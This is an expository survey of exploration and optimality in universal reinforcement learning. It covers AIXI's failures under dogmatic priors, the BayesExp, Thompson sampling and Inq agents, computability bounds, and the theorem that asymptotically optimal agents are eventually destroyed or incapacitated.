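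*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as naturally stopping exploration once it is certain enough about its environment. In this example, AIXI stops without any evidence about whether it is in the pit or the treasure environment. Both environments predict the same percepts for every action AIXI takes, so the ratio between their weights stays the same as in the prior. According to Leike, the underlying problem is that the agent knows little at first and has to rely on its prior, then explores too little to correct the prior's bias.

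### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's result means that for every prior there is some environment in which AIXI fails. That environment depends on the prior and may be unusual, so the result does not rule out that AIXI succeeds in every bandit problem, or in every sequence prediction task. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee holds for all universal priors, which are priors that give positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class.

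AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which acts as the programming language for measuring program length. This choice matters little for prediction. A program in one language needs only a fixed number of extra bits to run in another, so changing the language adds at most a constant to the bound on the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence. Leike and Hutter proved that nothing similar holds for AIXI.

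Leike and Hutter's main example, the dogmatic prior, is built from any universal prior, any computable deterministic policy π and a small number ε. Each environment gets a dogmatic twin that behaves like the original as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first deviation, the twin gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. In the version of the proof in Leike's thesis, the new prior moves a share 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its twin. Every environment keeps a positive weight, so the prior is still universal. This corresponds to a new programming language in which the twins have short programs and the original environments have slightly longer programs than before.

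Take ε = 0.01 and suppose that the agent has followed π so far. The twins and the originals have made identical predictions, so they still hold 99 and 1 per cent of the weight. If the agent leaves π now, it expects nothing from the twins and at most 1 from the originals, which gives a value of at most

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

If AIXI keeps following π, the twins and the originals give the same predictions. AIXI therefore keeps following π whenever the original mixture estimates the value of π at more than 0.01. Following π never tests whether deviating from π leads to hell, so AIXI makes the same comparison at the next step, with the same weights on twins and originals.

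The agent can stop following π only if its estimate of π's value falls below ε, when it may have little to lose by switching. In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, an online forum discussion, π outputs "I am stupid" at every step. Someone could try to make the agent stop by withholding all reward. But if ε is tiny, an occasional accidental reward, caused by a cosmic ray for example, could keep the agent's estimate above ε.

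A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a lever that gives a reward 5 per cent of the time when the other lever gives one 95 per cent of the time. In a Markov decision process, AIXI may stay in any loop that yields some reward. Leike and Hutter also consider a prediction task with a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If the prior keeps AIXI following a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI receives an average reward of 1/3, less than the 1/2 it would get by tossing a coin.

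More generally, for any computable policy π and any tolerance, there is a single universal prior under which AIXI's initial value is within that tolerance of π's in every environment. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, AIXI only has to copy π's first 44 actions. There are finitely many histories of that length, and π has a positive estimated value after each of them, so one can choose ε below the smallest of these values.

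The change to the programming language is small by the usual measure, which is the number of extra bits needed to run any program of the old language in the new one. For ε = 0.01, about seven bits are enough. The change therefore adds at most about seven bits to a predictor's total code length, but it may make AIXI lose most of its possible reward at every step.

Requiring short translations in both directions would not exclude such languages if π is simple, because translating the other way mainly requires a description of π, which would then be short. The requirement also presupposes a reference language, which might itself be a bad one. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to single out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another. He looked for a stable distribution over machines and found that none exists.

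If the class of environments contains only ergodic Markov decision processes and the horizon grows, the Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal under every prior with positive weights. Such a class contains no hell, since some policy can always get the agent out of any state, so a dogmatic prior cannot deter the agent from exploring by giving a hell high probability. It is not enough for the true environment to be ergodic, because AIXI's mixture still includes environments with hells, and AIXI can rule out a particular hell only by doing what supposedly leads to it.

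Leike and Hutter's second example, the indifference prior, applies to agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. With two actions, the machine reads the first m bits of each program as a mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before the rest of the program receives it. So for every environment in which opening a door at a certain step leads to a better room, there is an equally weighted copy in which waiting at that step leads there instead. Averaged over all 2ᵐ masks, the forecasts do not depend on the agent's actions, so every policy is Bayes-optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This prior is more artificial than the dogmatic one, because every program must be longer than m bits and the result fails if the agent's lifetime is extended without changing the machine.

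### Pareto optimality

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Because all the weights are positive, such a policy would have a higher weighted average value than AIXI, but AIXI already has the highest possible average. The proof works for every universal prior, including a dogmatic one.

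But every other policy is Pareto optimal too. For a policy σ to Pareto dominate a policy π, the two must choose differently after some history h that both can produce. Consider an environment that first produces the percepts in h and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever if it does not. π does better than σ in this environment, so σ does not dominate π. If the policies first differ at step 11 and the discount factor is 0.9, π is ahead by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

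The program for this environment only has to contain one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if π is not. Leike and Hutter call it a buddy environment because π outperforms its rival there. Leike extended the proof to policies that randomise. The environment needs only a finite memory, so every policy is also Pareto optimal in many smaller classes of environments. Hutter had presented Pareto optimality only as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but it rules out no policies.

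He also proposed a stricter version, balanced Pareto optimality, which allows a rival policy to do better in some environments only if its losses in others are at least as large, with gains and losses weighted by the prior. This is equivalent to having the highest value in the mixture, and to having the highest score on the Legg–Hutter intelligence measure, which averages a policy's value over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI has the highest score by definition if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different prior.

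### Is the prior at fault, or the demand?

AIXI's defenders can accept all these results because, as *From AGI to ASI* points out, AIXI was never supposed to obtain the highest reward in every environment. No other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, and in that sense AIXI solves the problem of how much to explore.

From this point of view, AIXI makes a reasonable bet when it avoids the pit. Suppose that at some late step it gives weight p to the pit environment and weight q to one where a treasure is now available, and ignore everything else. Playing up is worth 0.5 in both environments, while playing down is worth almost 0 with the pit and 1 with the treasure, so playing down is better only if q is greater than p. If AIXI considers pits more likely than treasures, it should play up, even though this will be wrong in some environments.

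By contrast, an agent that plays down at steps 10, 1,000, 100,000 and so on meets the weak notion of optimality in the pit environment. Each time it climbs out of the pit, it has spent about half its life there, so it earns less than an agent that never falls. But no agent inside the pit could do better, so only the few dozen steps before each fall count as mistakes, and the average gap tends to zero.

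AIXI's failure under the dogmatic prior is harder to defend, because it occurs in simple environments and the prior satisfies the only formal requirement, universality. In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant blames that requirement rather than AIXI's design, since he expects similar examples to exist for updateless decision theory, a different account of rational choice. A better prior would remove the dogmatic examples. Orseau's examples exist for every prior, but a better one could confine them to environments that we have good reason to consider unlikely.

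What counts as a good reason remains unsolved. In a forum discussion of Cohen, Catt and Hutter's paper on self-destructive exploration, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why the paper did not simply recommend Bayes-optimality over asymptotic optimality. The reply was that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, so the recommendation would do little to specify how much an agent explores or learns. A Bayes-optimal agent may balance learning and safety better, but whether it does depends only on its prior.

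Asymptotic optimality does not refer to a prior. Leike considers it the only criterion he examined that is objective in this sense, applies to general environments, and is met by some policies but not others. Leike and Hutter had been less sure that it is a good criterion, since an agent can satisfy it by walking into traps and has to explore a great deal to do so. They left open what a good criterion would be. To be asymptotically optimal for every universal prior, an agent has to explore even when exploring is not the best choice under its prior.

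## Model-based agents that become optimal on average

Three model-based agents add the exploration that AIXI lacks by sometimes trying actions that seem suboptimal under their current beliefs. An agent by Lattimore and Hutter explores at random times, BayesExp explores when it expects to learn enough, and Thompson sampling explores when an untried action is best under a randomly drawn hypothesis. Lattimore and Hutter's agent and BayesExp are weakly optimal, while Thompson sampling is optimal in mean.

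### Random bursts of exploration

Lattimore and Hutter assume that the true environment μ is deterministic and appears on a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …, such as a list of all deterministic computable environments. At each step, their agent's model is the first environment on the list that would have produced the percepts received so far. The agent normally takes the optimal action in this model, but at step t it begins a burst of exploration with probability 1/t, picking every action at random for about log t steps.

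Under geometric discounting, this agent is weakly optimal with probability one in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The proof starts from the fact that the agent changes its model only finitely often. Once an environment makes a wrong prediction, it never fits the history again, so the agent only moves forward along the list, and it never moves past μ, which always fits. If μ is number 1,000 on the list, the agent changes its model at most 999 times. The final model ν may differ from μ, because it may be wrong about actions the agent has not tried.

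Suppose the average gap of the optimal policy for ν in μ did not tend to zero. The gap would then exceed some fixed amount on a substantial share of steps. The probabilities 1/t over those steps sum to infinity, so with probability one infinitely many bursts begin when the gap is large.

Let h be the effective horizon for a tolerance well below that gap. If ν correctly predicted the next h steps under both its own optimal policy and that of μ, it would rank the two policies correctly, and its own policy could not be much worse. So whenever the gap is large, ν mispredicts the next h steps under at least one of them. A burst whose random actions match that policy for h steps refutes ν. With two actions, each long enough burst does this with probability 2⁻ʰ. Among infinitely many such bursts, at least one almost surely matches the policy, which contradicts the assumption that ν is the final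 model. The lemma Lattimore and Hutter use mentions only errors about the optimal policy for μ. An overoptimistic model may be wrong only about its own policy, but the same argument covers that case.

The bursts have to lengthen because h grows as the tolerance shrinks. Suppose that playing up always gives a reward of 0.1, while the tenth down in a row and every later down give a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, always playing down is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. An agent whose bursts always last five steps could find this reward only if one burst began exactly when another ended. The probability of that at step t falls like 1/t². These probabilities have a finite sum, so back-to-back bursts happen only finitely often, and the agent may never find the reward. Bursts of ten steps would be long enough here, but too short to find a reward that takes 15 downs to unlock.

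The share of time the agent spends exploring nevertheless tends to zero. With natural logarithms, the agent begins about 14 bursts on average in the first million steps and spends roughly 100 steps exploring. The steps just before a burst also count as mistakes, because the value at those steps includes the coming losses. With a horizon of 44 steps, this adds about 600 steps, which keeps the total below 0.1 per cent of the million.

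By the same numbers, the theorem guarantees little within any realistic lifetime. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, h is 22. A burst matches a particular sequence of 22 actions with a probability of about one in four million, and the agent makes only about 14 bursts in its first million steps.

This agent is not strongly optimal. In the environment where up gives 0.5 and down gives 0, it earns an average of 0.25 per step during a burst. As the bursts become longer than the horizon, the gap between its value and the optimal value at the start of each burst approaches 0.25, and new bursts keep occurring forever. Lattimore and Hutter expected their theorem to extend to horizons that grow no faster than log t if the bursts were longer and started with a different probability.

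They also believed that a similar exploration component would make AIXI weakly optimal, and that it should be possible to cover stochastic environments. Their rule for choosing a model does not work directly in stochastic environments, because no history can rule out an environment that gives every percept a positive probability. An agent that always followed the first consistent environment could therefore keep a bad model forever.

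### BayesExp: exploring when there is enough to learn

BayesExp uses AIXI's mixture instead of a single model. It decides whether to explore by calculating how much it could learn. Leike attributes the agent to Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis.

The entropy of the agent's beliefs is −Σ w log₂ w, where w ranges over the posterior weights of the environments in the class. It measures in bits how uncertain the agent is about which environment it is in. The expected information gain of a policy over a number of steps is the expected fall in this entropy. With equal weights on the good door and the bad door, the entropy is one bit. Waiting has an expected gain of zero, while opening the door has a gain of one bit, because the reward on the next step reveals which door it was.

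BayesExp has a threshold θₜ that falls to zero over time. At each decision, it calculates the highest expected information gain any policy could achieve within the effective horizon for tolerance θₜ. If this exceeds θₜ, the agent follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one action that is optimal in the mixture, then recalculates. In the door example, AIXI waits forever, but BayesExp opens the door as soon as the threshold is below one bit. If the good door had a weight of only 0.01, the entropy would be about 0.08 bits, and BayesExp would open the door once the threshold fell below that.

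Information gain differs from surprise. An agent that sought out unpredictable percepts could spend all its time watching coin tosses. Leike notes that this happens to agents that maximise the entropy of their percepts in stochastic environments. Once an agent knows that a coin is fair, it learns nothing about its environment from further tosses, so their expected information gain is zero.

Lattimore's theorem covers any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones. BayesExp is weakly optimal in such a class if its horizon Hₜ for tolerance θₜ never shrinks and Hₜ/θₜ grows more slowly than the agent's age t. Suitable tolerances exist whenever the horizon for every fixed tolerance grows more slowly than t.

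The condition on Hₜ/θₜ limits the time spent exploring, which is easiest to see if the prior has finite entropy, say one bit. Each exploration phase before step t has an expected information gain of more than θₜ, and the total expected gain is at most one bit, so the expected number of phases is at most 1/θₜ. If θₜ is 1/√t and the discount factor is 0.9, there are an average of at most 1,000 exploration phases by step one million, each lasting at most 66 steps, which is 6.6 per cent of the agent's time. By step 100 million, the bound falls to about 0.9 per cent. These bounds apply to averages over environments drawn from the prior. In the true environment μ, the expected number of phases can be larger by a factor of at most 1/w(μ), which does not change with time.

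When BayesExp is not exploring, no policy is expected to give it much more information. The mixture therefore predicts the results of every policy well, including policies that the agent does not follow. For example, suppose the true environment has a posterior weight of 0.1 and the highest expected information gain of any policy is 0.001 bits. For every policy, the mixture's expected log loss is then at most 0.01 bits higher than that of the true probabilities, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most 0.06. Each policy's value under the mixture is therefore close to its true value, so the policy that is optimal under the mixture is close to optimal in the true environment.

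Leike considers a simpler plan in which the agent explores until the Bayes-optimal policy is good enough and then never explores again. The agent cannot carry out this plan, because it would need to know the true environment to check whether the policy is good enough. BayesExp can always check its expected information gain, because this depends only on its own beliefs, and the falling threshold makes it explore again whenever something remains to be learned.

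### Thompson sampling: acting on a random hypothesis

Thompson sampling dates from 1933, when Thompson proposed it for bandit problems. The version that Leike and colleagues analyse draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights. It follows that environment's optimal policy for an effective horizon, then draws again. The tolerance that defines the horizon falls to zero over time.

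Suppose the agent gives weight 0.01 to the hypothesis that the door is good and 0.99 to the hypothesis that it is bad. In each phase, Thompson sampling draws the first hypothesis with probability 0.01 and, if it does, opens the door. Otherwise it waits, which leaves the weights unchanged. If each phase lasts 44 steps, it opens the door after about 4,400 steps on average, whether the door is actually good or bad.

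Following one sampled hypothesis for a whole horizon makes long tests likely enough to happen. Suppose three downs in a row unlock a reward under hypotheses with a total weight of 0.01. At any given time, an agent that drew a new hypothesis at every step would complete the test with a probability of only about one in a million, while an agent that commits to its draw does so with a probability of one in a hundred.

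The theorem of Leike and colleagues covers every countable class that contains the true environment, including classes of stochastic environments, and it needs no condition on how fast the horizon grows. In every such class, Thompson sampling is optimal in mean. Leike gives an intuitive explanation in terms of the environments that the agent might draw:

- If the optimal policy for the drawn environment is also nearly optimal in μ, the agent loses little by following it.
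- If the drawn environment promises more reward than any policy can obtain in μ, the agent receives less than promised, and the drawn environment loses weight.
- If the drawn environment promises less than μ can give, following its policy may teach the agent nothing. But the agent also draws μ from time to time, and it then receives more than the pessimistic environment considered possible, so that environment loses weight too.

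In stochastic environments, an agent may receive poor rewards through bad luck, so the proof is different. It starts from the fact that the posterior weights converge with probability one. From some time on, a finite set of environments that includes μ has almost all the weight, and each environment in the set has at least some minimum weight m.

Merging works whichever environment in the class is the true one. Leike and colleagues use this to show that the posterior-weighted average distance between the environments' forecasts and the mixture's also tends to zero in expectation. The forecasts of the environment ρ that the agent draws therefore probably match μ's forecasts of what will happen to the agent.

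The proof must still show that the predictions of μ and ρ converge for particular policies, not just for the agent's own future. This holds because the agent follows the optimal policy of every environment in the finite set with some minimum probability. Even in the middle of a phase, the probability that the agent drew a given environment for this phase and will draw it again for the next is at least m². If the predictions of μ and ρ for one of these policies differed by 0.05 and m were 0.1, their predictions for the agent's own future would differ by at least 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. So as their predictions for the agent's future converge, their predictions for these policies converge too.

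Write π(μ) and π(ρ) for the optimal policies in the two environments. Up to errors that tend to zero,

V∗(μ, h) ≈ V(π(μ), ρ, h) ≤ V∗(ρ, h) ≈ V(π(ρ), μ, h)

The agent's current policy, π(ρ), is therefore nearly optimal in μ. Each step of the argument holds with probability approaching one, and the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value never exceeds 1, so the expected gap tends to zero.

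Thompson sampling is not enough for strong optimality, as Leike and colleagues show with a class of environments. In the true environment, playing β always gives a reward of 0.5. Playing α gives 0 and moves the agent away, and it needs another step without reward to return. The class also contains, for every k, an environment in which playing α twice in a row unlocks a reward of 1 after step k. Before step k, this environment is indistinguishable from the true one. After step k, it keeps at least its prior weight until the agent has tried α twice, so at some point the agent almost surely draws it, or another whose optimal policy makes the same test. This happens again for later values of k, so the agent never stops testing.

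Thompson sampling then fails in the same way as an agent that tosses one coin and commits to a whole test. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight back just after the first α is worth 0.45, while playing α again is worth at most 0.405, so a gap of at least 0.045 recurs forever. Leike and colleagues expected that drawing a new environment at every step could make Thompson sampling strongly optimal, under strong assumptions about discounting. They left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal and whether any randomised agent could be strongly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter later proved that an agent called Inq is strongly optimal.

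Thompson sampling explores more selectively than BayesExp. Suppose a third door leads to a room where the reward is always 0, but where the walls reveal which of many environments the agent is in. BayesExp may enter to read the walls, but Thompson sampling never does, because no environment's optimal policy enters the room. Thompson sampling does not have to learn to predict the results of all policies, so Leike and colleagues call its exploration more reward-oriented.

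Thompson sampling can still explore far more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. Their example has n possible environments and n + 1 levers. The first lever always gives a reward of 1 − δ, with δ small, and one of the others always gives 1, but the agent does not know which. The rest give 0. With n = 100, δ = 0.01 and equal weights, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first lever and loses 1 unit of reward over 100 steps compared with the best policy. Thompson sampling looks for the lever that gives 1 and loses about 50, even if it draws a new environment at every step.

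A suitable prior can reduce this loss. AIXI's environment class includes the mixture itself, so the prior can give the mixture a weight of, say, 0.99. Thompson sampling then acts like the Bayes-optimal agent 99 per cent of the time, and the remaining draws provide enough exploration to make it optimal in mean. Increasing the weight on the mixture can bring Thompson sampling's initial value in the mixture arbitrarily close to AIXI's, but it also makes exploration rarer.

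### From optimality in mean to low regret

Because Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, its regret per step tends to zero in recoverable environments, where an agent loses less and less value by following another policy before switching to the optimal one. This result also requires positive, decreasing discount weights and a horizon that grows more slowly than the time step t.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discounting. Suppose that a mistake always takes ten steps to repair, during which the agent receives no reward. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, those steps carry 65 per cent of the weight on future rewards, no matter when the mistake happens. Leike and colleagues suggest giving step t the weight exp(−√t)/√t instead. Ten lost steps then carry about 39 per cent of the weight at step 100 and 0.5 per cent at step one million. With any growing horizon, an environment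 is recoverable if it has finitely many states and every state can always be reached from every other, even if the agent observes the states only partially.

The horizon must not grow too fast either. Suppose that from step t₀ onwards, the expected return of the best policy exceeds that of the agent by less than a small number η, with each return counted from the history that its own policy has produced. Recoverability makes this comparison possible even though the two policies have led to different situations. A lemma by Leike and colleagues then bounds the total regret over m steps by

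t₀ + η(m − t₀ + 1) + H(1 + η)/(1 − η)

where H is the effective horizon at step m for tolerance η. With the suggested discounting and η = 0.01, this horizon is about 9,200 steps at step one million. If t₀ is 10,000, the regret over a million steps is at most about 29,300, or 0.03 per step. If H grew in proportion to m, the last term would not become small after division by m, and the agent could repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life exploring.

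Low regret does not imply optimality in mean. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0 and another always gives 1, and an agent pulls the worse one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses about 20 units of reward in the first million steps, but with a discount factor of 0.9, its value is at least 0.1 below optimal each time it pulls that lever.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment and maximises its discounted return may have high regret. Suppose it must choose once between a reward of 1 for ten steps followed by 0 forever, and a reward of 0.6 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option has a normalised value of 0.65 and the second 0.6, so the first is optimal. Over 1,000 steps, however, the first gives a total reward of 10 and the second gives 600.

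### How far these agents are from computable

No program can carry out these agents' policies exactly for the class of all computable environments, but some policies are further from computable than others. A function is limit computable if a program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if the program cannot indicate when it has settled. Limit-computable functions are exactly those that a program could compute with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will stop.

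AIXI's values are limit computable. A program can run all candidate environments in parallel and add the weight of each one once it has produced the observed percepts. The resulting estimates converge to the true values, but the agent cannot tell how close they are. Choosing the best action exactly is harder because two actions may have equal value. Improving estimates eventually reveal any difference, but the agent can never confirm a tie from them. It can ignore ties if it accepts any action whose value is within a fixed tolerance of the best.

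The table gives upper bounds from Leike, who extended his earlier work with Hutter on the computability of AIXI. The bounds for the optimal policy in a known environment also require a computable discount function.

| Policy | Exact version | Version with a fixed tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy in a known computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
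| Most informative policy, finite horizon | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| BayesExp | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |

AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal Turing machine. If it were, there would be a computable environment that gave reward 0 as long as the agent acted like AIXI, and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI would learn that its own policy earns no reward there. As with the pit environment, the environment's prior weight would keep the estimated value of deviating above a fixed positive number, so AIXI would eventually deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

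Allowing a tolerance does not always make AIXI computable. Leike constructs a universal Turing machine for which any policy within 1/9 of optimal in AIXI's mixture would solve the halting problem. He also describes exact AIXI as not limit computable, but his proof of that stronger claim is for the optimal policy in a specially built environment that programs can approximate only from below. For AIXI itself, he proves only that some versions are at least as hard as the halting problem.

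Exact BayesExp has the same problem with ties, and Leike expects that it is not limit computable. He therefore replaces its two policies with approximations. At step t, the modified agent uses a reward-seeking policy within 2⁻ᵗ of optimal and an information-seeking policy within θₜ/2 of optimal. This agent is limit computable and weakly optimal in all computable stochastic environments, provided that the thresholds θₜ are computable and Hₜ/(tθₜ) tends to zero.

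For deterministic policies, this is the lowest level possible, since no computable one is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. But it does not yield a usable program. To act in finite time, the agent has to stop refining its guesses at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the deterministic agent becomes computable, and it is then not weakly optimal in its contrary environment.

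## Strong optimality by exploring for information, and its price

Lattimore and Hutter's agent and Thompson sampling are not strongly optimal, because they commit to exploring for many steps at a time. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem with the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, which decides at every step whether to explore. They proved that Inq is strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon is bounded. Two years later, they proved that in a sufficiently dangerous world, an agent with such a guarantee either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so.

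### How Inq decides when to explore

When Inq is not exploring, it takes the action that is optimal under its mixture, as AIXI does. Its prior resembles AIXI's but multiplies every program length by a constant slightly above 1. This gives the prior a finite entropy, which the proof uses.

Inq explores by means of expeditions. An m-step expedition is a plan for the next m actions, which may depend on the percepts that arrive along the way. Let G(m, t) be the highest expected information gain of any m-step expedition that starts at step t. As with BayesExp, this is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. At step t, Inq considers the best expedition of every length m that starts now, and also the best ones that started k steps ago, for every k below m. It takes the next action of each such expedition with probability

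ρ(t, m, k) = min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G(m, t − k)}

where η is a constant that controls how readily Inq explores. With the remaining probability, it takes the action that is optimal in the mixture. For each length m there are at most m starting times, so all the exploration probabilities together add up to at most 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) + …, which equals 1.

In the door example, suppose the good door has a weight of only 0.001 and η is 1. The agent learns nothing from a one-step expedition, because opening the door gives a reward of 0 in either case. A two-step expedition that opens the door has an expected gain of about 0.011 bits, so Inq opens the door with probability at least 0.011 at every step. Thompson sampling would open it in one phase out of a thousand. Once the door is open, the agent has nothing left to learn.

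Inq has to consider expeditions that started earlier, because otherwise it would never get past the first step of an expedition. To complete an m-step expedition, it must choose that expedition m times in a row, which happens with probability ρᵐ. For three steps, ρ is at most 1/36, so Inq completes a given expedition with a probability of at most about one in 47,000. For ten steps, the probability is about 4 × 10⁻³¹. This is very inefficient, but it avoids the recurring losses of an agent that commits to whole expeditions.

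Inq's exploration probability depends on what it can learn at the time. A fixed schedule for exploration would not be enough. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* considers agents that explore with probability 1/t at step t, and environments with features that become visible ever more rarely. For example, suppose a lever works only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring at those steps add up to 1, so the agent almost surely explores at only finitely many of them. If the exploration probability fell more slowly, the agent would still miss events that are even rarer.

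### Why the gap tends to zero

The first part of the proof shows that exploration fades. Three-step expeditions that start at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on do not overlap. Inq completes each one with probability ρ³, and its expected gain from doing so is at least ρ/η, because ρ never exceeds η times that gain. Each expedition therefore adds at least ρ⁴/η to the expected total gain, which cannot exceed the entropy S of the prior.

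As with BayesExp, the total in the true environment μ can be larger by a factor of at most 1/w(μ). Counting all m possible offsets for the starting times, the expected sum of ρᵐ⁺¹ over the agent's whole life is at most

m · η · S / w(μ)

Because this is finite, ρ tends to zero with probability one for every length m. The total exploration probability also tends to zero, because very long expeditions contribute little to it. For example, those of 100 steps or more together contribute at most 0.01.

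The bound allows a lot of exploration. With an entropy of 10 bits, a prior weight of 0.01 for the true environment and η = 1, the bound for three-step expeditions is 3,000. Since (1/36)⁴ is about one in 1.7 million, ρ could stay at its maximum of 1/36 for about five billion steps without exceeding the bound.

The second part shows that exploration cannot fade while the agent is still wrong about some plan. Suppose that for some m-step plan, the mixture's probability for some outcome differs from the true probability by d. The plan's expected information gain is then at least d² times the posterior weight of μ, and the best m-step expedition gains at least as much. The posterior weight of μ never approaches zero, so if such errors kept recurring, ρ would keep returning to some fixed positive level. But ρ tends to zero, so the errors must too. Inq's forecasts therefore become correct for every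 plan of a fixed length, including plans it does not follow.

With π(μ) and π(ξ) for the optimal policies in the true environment and in the mixture, this gives, up to errors that tend to zero,

V∗(μ, h) ≈ V(π(μ), ξ, h) ≤ V(π(ξ), ξ, h) ≈ V(π(ξ), μ, h) ≈ V(Inq, μ, h)

The last step holds because Inq follows π(ξ) except when it explores. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, only the next 44 steps matter. If the total exploration probability is at most 0.0001 at each of these steps, Inq follows π(ξ) throughout with probability above 99.5 per cent.

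The proof requires a horizon that stays bounded over time, as under geometric discounting. Inq's forecasts become accurate for any fixed number of steps, but not necessarily for a number that grows with the time step t. For example, an error of k/(k + t) in forecasts for the next k steps tends to zero as t grows if k is fixed, but is always ½ if k = t. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq is not strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon and, more tentatively, that no agent is.

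The theorem ruling out strongly optimal deterministic policies does not apply to Inq, because Inq explores at random. Inq is not computable for the class of all computable environments, but it would be for a finite class.

### Inq in grid worlds

Cohen and colleagues also compared an approximate version of Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. Each agent moved around a grid of 10 × 10 or 20 × 20 cells. One cell had a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent entered the cell. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and planned six steps ahead, estimating values from 600 sampled futures. Inq's constant η was 1, and the results were averages over 50 simulations.

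On the small grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On the large grid, Inq and BayesExp were again similar, and both did better than Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling probably did worse because it often drew a hypothesis in which the dispenser was more than six steps away. Its planner then found no reward within reach, so the agent moved at random, while Inq and BayesExp always had an incentive to visit new cells.

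Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes that an implementation of Inq can outperform other known asymptotically optimal agents. His own experiment supports this only for the comparison with Thompson sampling on the large grid. It also provides little evidence about strong optimality. The agent plans only six steps ahead, which limits its expeditions to six steps, and those steps carry about 6 per cent of the weight in the return. Exploring well in such a grid just means visiting new cells, and no cell is dangerous.

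### Agents that try everything

The 2021 theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* concerns dangerous environments. It applies to any event, meaning any set of infinite histories, such as the set in which the agent gets destroyed. The proof does not depend on the definition of destruction. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are 0, that the agent's actions no longer affect its percepts, or that a particular person reading the history would judge the agent destroyed.

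A context is a set of finite histories, such as all those that end with the agent at the edge of a cliff. An event is accessible infinitely often if there are a computable deterministic policy, a context that a program can recognise, a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0 such that

- the context occurs infinitely often, and
- following the policy for k steps from that context always causes the event with a probability of at least ε.

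Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible. If destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the agent incapacitated.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not repeatedly come arbitrarily close to 1. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, then with probability one every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The agent is therefore eventually destroyed or incapacitated.

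The proof shows that such an agent tries everything. Suppose it reaches the cliff edge infinitely often but jumps only five times. Consider an environment identical to the true one until the sixth jump, after which every reward is 1. This environment is computable, and the agent has the same experiences in it because it never jumps a sixth time. Each time it stands at the edge, jumping would be worth 1, while its own value stays below 1 by a fixed amount. The agent is therefore not strongly optimal in that environment, which is a contradiction.

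The argument extends to longer plans one action at a time. If an agent takes the first action of a plan infinitely often, it infinitely often reaches a point where the second action might lead to heaven, so it must take that action infinitely often too. So if destruction is accessible infinitely often, the agent makes infinitely many attempts, each with a probability of at least ε of destroying it. If that probability is 0.01 for every attempt, the agent survives 1,000 attempts with a probability of about 0.00004.

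One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent has to resolve such questions.

Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in environments without traps will fall into traps if there are any. The new theorem shows that even asymptotic optimality, under which past mistakes don't count, requires too much exploration for the agent to stay safe.

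### How much the premises carry

The proof requires the heaven environments to belong to the class in which the agent is optimal. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that this class includes universes whose laws of physics suddenly change tomorrow. The reader argued that we know ours will not change, so we can act optimally without exploring so exhaustively. The paper's co-author replied that we are only fairly sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. An agent that considers a heaven beyond the cliff very unlikely may stay away from the edge, but it then has no guarantee of optimality in every computable environment, so the theorem does not apply to it.

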